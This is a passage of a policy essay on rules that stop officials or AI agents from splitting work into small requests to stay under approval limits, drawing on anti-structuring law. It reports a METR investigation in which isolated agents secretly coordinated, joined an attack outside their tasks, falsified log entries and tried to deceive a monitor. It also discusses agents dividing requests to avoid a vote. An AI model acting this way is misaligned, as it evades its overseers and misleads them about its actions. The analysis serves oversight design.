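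The rule could also link too many actions. Nearly all the work in a project traces back to its director, so if a shared superior were enough, the software would treat everything as one purpose and hold it all. GDF wanted a second sign before a bank links payments from a shared device, and the same approach would work here. The twelve tasks share two signs, the kind of company they concern and the official who receives the results. If the subordinates kept the results and described them to the official in person, only the first sign would remain. The EU can't yet show how well its own test works, because the new rules apply from 10 July 2027, according to Mondaq.

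An official could stay under the 30-day limit by spreading work out. Running eleven tasks every 30 days would never require approval and would use about 120,000 agent-hours in a year. A second limit of, say, 40,000 agent-hours over any 365 days would cut the work possible without approval by two-thirds. The EU counts a model's training over its whole lifetime, but a lifetime limit wouldn't suit ongoing work such as protecting hospitals from hackers, because the total would eventually pass any limit.

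The rule also needs to define what counts as the project's knowledge. An AGI project should be responsible for any connection that could be found in its logs, even if nobody looked, because software can keep a running total of every task officials request. The project would then gain nothing by keeping the three subordinates apart, just as Bownes would not let a bank benefit from dividing knowledge among its employees.

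The rule works only for systems whose operator controls access, so it doesn't cover people who run a model on their own machines. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

### Who gives consent

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a project's board could decide lower-risk, reversible matters by simple majority and require a larger majority for consequential decisions that may be irreversible. With five approvers, searching the telephone networks for weaknesses might require three votes, and breaking in might require four. But nobody can take back knowledge of a weakness once an official has it, so the search should probably require four votes too.

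The paper also proposes limiting the board, as far as possible, to judging whether a system is technically safe, and keeping the board out of geopolitical decisions about how to use AI so that it doesn't become too powerful. Such a board would have no reason to refuse an agent that searches telephone networks without malfunctioning, because that agent is technically safe. The approvers in the example therefore have to be people who are allowed to ask what the work is for, such as a judge and legislators from more than one party.

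*Who Can Say No?* proposes making a named person responsible for each consequential decision and giving a supervisor the authority to stop it. The named person would also answer for the standing instructions that agents follow. An official could tell agents once to examine any network they come across, and no one would file another request. The project would therefore have to count all the resulting work under that official's name.

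An approver's silence should count as refusal. If it counted as consent, as it does when the president notifies Congress of an arms sale, an official could submit fifty programmes on a Friday and wait for the deadline to pass. But this rule lets one approver block urgent work by not answering, so the project would need substitutes who can vote if an approver hasn't answered after a day or two.

Forethought wants information about people's use of AI systems shared with many of a project's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies outside the project. Unlike a SAR, a hold can't be secret, because the official learns of it when the twelfth task doesn't start. The warnings at 50% and 80% can be secret, and they should go only to the approvers, because an official who received one on 30 June would know to slow down.

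### An honest programme over the same limit

Now suppose a team in the same project checks the computer systems of forty hospitals and repairs any weaknesses it finds. Each hospital takes 300 agent-hours, and the team wants to finish within 30 days. The total is 12,000 agent-hours, more than the telephone plan. After 33 hospitals the team has used 9,900 agent-hours, so the software holds the 34th task, leaving seven hospitals waiting for repairs.

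A better way of counting would not distinguish the two programmes. As Forethought notes, people have to find a vulnerability before they can patch it, so attack and defence start with the same work. The useful difference is the owners' consent, which the logs don't record. The hospitals asked for the help, while the telephone companies don't know that anyone is looking. An approver can check by phoning the owner, although a security service will sometimes have a lawful reason not to ask.

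The hospital team could avoid the interruption by applying on the first day for 12,000 agent-hours on forty named hospitals, with an end date. One vote would then cover the month. Approval for a whole programme would have to be quick. Otherwise teams would avoid it, the way many banks avoid CTR exemptions, and keep their programmes small. The software would also have to confine the agents to the hospitals on the list, so nobody could add a telephone company to an approved programme.

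### Stopping a task without accusing anyone

The hold applies to both programmes for the same reason and, like a CTR, does not imply wrongdoing. The software needs only a total and a link between the tasks to impose it. The approvers may refuse the telephone plan because it is dangerous, even if the official sincerely believes it will protect the country.

Punishing someone is different, because a rule that punished the pattern alone would convict all three subordinates and the hospital team. One subordinate helped plan the split. The second believed the tasks were unrelated security tests. The third wondered why each of three people had to make four requests and deliberately avoided asking.

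Purpose to evade is the best of the four structuring intent standards for a criminal offence. Under it, the planner would be guilty but the second subordinate would not. If prosecutors also had to prove that defendants knew they were breaking the law, the project could make this easy to prove for ordinary staff by having them sign a copy of the rule every year. It would still be hard to prove for leaders, who can appoint a lawyer to tell them that splitting is lawful.

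The third subordinate is the hard case. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses wilful blindness, the doctrine that treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it. Under that doctrine, the subordinate would count as knowing about the split, but someone can know about a plan without sharing its purpose. An offence for officials should therefore also cover knowingly helping another person to split a request.

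Australia's standard makes a defendant disprove the suspected purpose. That seems too harsh when the penalty is prison, but reasonable when it is suspending an official's access to the agents. Unlike Ginsburg's shopkeeper, officials would have to record a reason with every request, so an innocent official would have evidence to show. Losing access for a month is also much less serious than losing a business's bank account.

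### When an agent does the splitting

Suppose the senior official tells an agent to have all twelve companies checked by 6 July and to avoid delays, but never mentions the limit. The agent finds that requests above 10,000 agent-hours wait for a vote, so it divides the work and sends it through three accounts, which evades the rule without any person having decided to evade it.

*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an autonomous system "inserts a non-culpable decision-making process" between a person and a crime, which hides the person's intent. Corporate criminal liability doesn't fully solve this, because it still requires a guilty employee whose state of mind a court can attribute to the company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that punishing one AI agent is unlikely to deter the next, because each new agent starts from scratch.

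One answer is to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. LawAI calls this the Fictive Approach and explains that it fails for laws that apply only to AI agents, since no person could break them. It could work for split requests, which a human assistant could also send, but not for a rule that forbids agents to pool their working hours. Even for split requests, a court would have to imagine the human assistant's purpose, which is the fact in dispute.

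In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design and use the program would have to meet an objective standard of reasonable care, even where the law requires proof that a human actor acted with purpose. They argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. On this view, splitting the telephone work foreseeably meant that no one voted on it, and a court could ask whether the official took reasonable steps to prevent that.

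Their main reason is that courts examine people's states of mind partly to protect human liberty, and an AI program has no liberty to protect. This is convincing when the result is a hold or a fine on the project, but less so when it is prison, because a human would serve the sentence. An official could be careless about an agent's methods without meaning to escape approval, and carelessness is a weak ground for convicting someone of a crime that otherwise requires purpose.

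Gervais and Nay offer a middle course of looking at the decision to use the agent. A person is reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. To find out what users can be expected to know, Gervais and Nay asked an agent to build a working server and set up obstacles such as missing software and blocked permissions. Across fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to another goal. It succeeded more often when the obstacles were most severe than when they were mild, apparently because it dropped the failing approach and tried something new.

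An approval limit is also an obstacle, but the obstacle in the experiment was a technical fault, not a rule, so the experiment doesn't prove that the official should have expected an agent to split its requests. A written warning would prove it. If the approvers tell the official in July that an agent has been dividing requests, and the official gives it the same instructions in August, a prosecutor can use the warning to show what the official knew. Gervais and Nay would still keep criminal law as a backstop and leave most cases to regulators and civil courts.

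*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a possible division of duties in which developers must ensure that agents follow the law, organisations that deploy them are liable without proof of fault, and users must avoid illegal agents. In private business, each party has some reason to watch the others. A government AGI project might be developer, deployer and user at once, and would then owe all three duties to itself.

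### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The split in the telephone example begins with a request, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case with no such request. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

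The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. METR chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that began with this agent.

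A rule that adds up requests would have missed this, because the only requests were for ordinary tests, but a rule that measures what agents do to outside systems might have caught it. If the 700 agents had each spent 15 hours on the attack (an invented figure), the total would have been 10,500 agent-hours, although no single agent would have come near the limit. The software would also need to track messages between agents to establish that they shared a purpose. Financial law has no close equivalent, because cash deposits, unlike agents, can't recruit one another.

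The case also weakens the assumption that a project can know whatever its logs contain. In about 7% of the agent records METR examined, agents had falsified entries, all in small ways that METR could recognise. More skilful changes would have been harder to find. Agents therefore shouldn't be able to write to the log that counts their hours.

Reading such logs is also a large job. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the published account, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

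The agents that wanted to falsify records of their actions stated the plan openly in their written reasoning, and METR saw no sign that they wanted to alter the reasoning itself. This would help a prosecutor prove purpose, which the jury in MacPherson's case had to infer from 32 deposits. If an agent writes in its reasoning that using 900 agent-hours will avoid a vote, the approvers can read the agent's purpose directly, although they would still need to establish the official's.

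### Objections to counting actions together

If the software holds 30 programmes a week and each takes two hours to read, every approver needs 60 hours a week, and most will tire and start to sign without reading. Takáts's model suggests that automatic flags that take little effort to produce would make this worse. The project would have to set the limit with the approvers' time in mind and approve legitimate programmes in advance. It could also add invented split projects to the queue, as the Aurora team planted launderers in its data, and count how many the approvers catch.

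Delay also creates a political risk. Forethought warns that overly cautious rules could reduce productivity, which would make them easier for someone who wants power to remove. A leader who wanted to abolish the approvals could point to the seven hospitals. A somewhat higher limit may therefore protect more than a strict one, because officials are less likely to come to hate it and it is more likely to survive.

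Defence officials will object that outsiders can't see secret work, which is a serious argument against publishing what the agents do but a much weaker one against counting it. A cleared legislator can read a classified plan, and the public can learn, for example, that the approvers considered 40 programmes and refused three. Forethought likewise proposes redacted versions for the public. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but if only the people running a project know what it does, they can misuse it without anyone else finding out.

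The privacy objection is harder to answer. To total work by purpose, software has to examine everyone's requests, including those of an employee who is using an agent to draft a complaint about the director. The director could then use the log to find critics. GDF raised a narrower privacy concern when it asked AMLA to confirm that firms need not collect extra technical data just to link transactions. An AGI project could follow that principle by using only the records it already keeps for security. It could also let people read the requests behind a total only after the total triggers a warning, and keep confidential complaints out of the system. These limits would do little to protect employees unless someone outside the director's control holds the log.

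Finally, agents as well as people can use a published limit to work out how to stay below it. The agents in the OpenAI test had read a paper about the test and concluded that a checker would examine how they reached their answers. They worked hard to deceive that checker, which OpenAI had never switched on. An agent that reads "10,000 agent-hours" in a rulebook could just as easily plan its work to stay under that figure.

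The limit still has to be public if splitting is a crime, because officials need fair warning of what they may not do. The project can keep other things secret, such as the signs that link tasks and the choice of tasks for random review. Suppose reviewers open 5% of all tasks at random, whatever their size:

> Chance that reviewers open at least one of *n* tasks = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that reviewers find at least one of the twelve telephone tasks is about 46%. If the official divides the same 10,800 agent-hours into 100 tasks of 108 each, the chance rises to more than 99%. Smaller tasks look more innocent, but there are more of them to find. Reviewers would also have to ask where a task's results went, since a task that small may look harmless to anyone who doesn't trace its results to the official.
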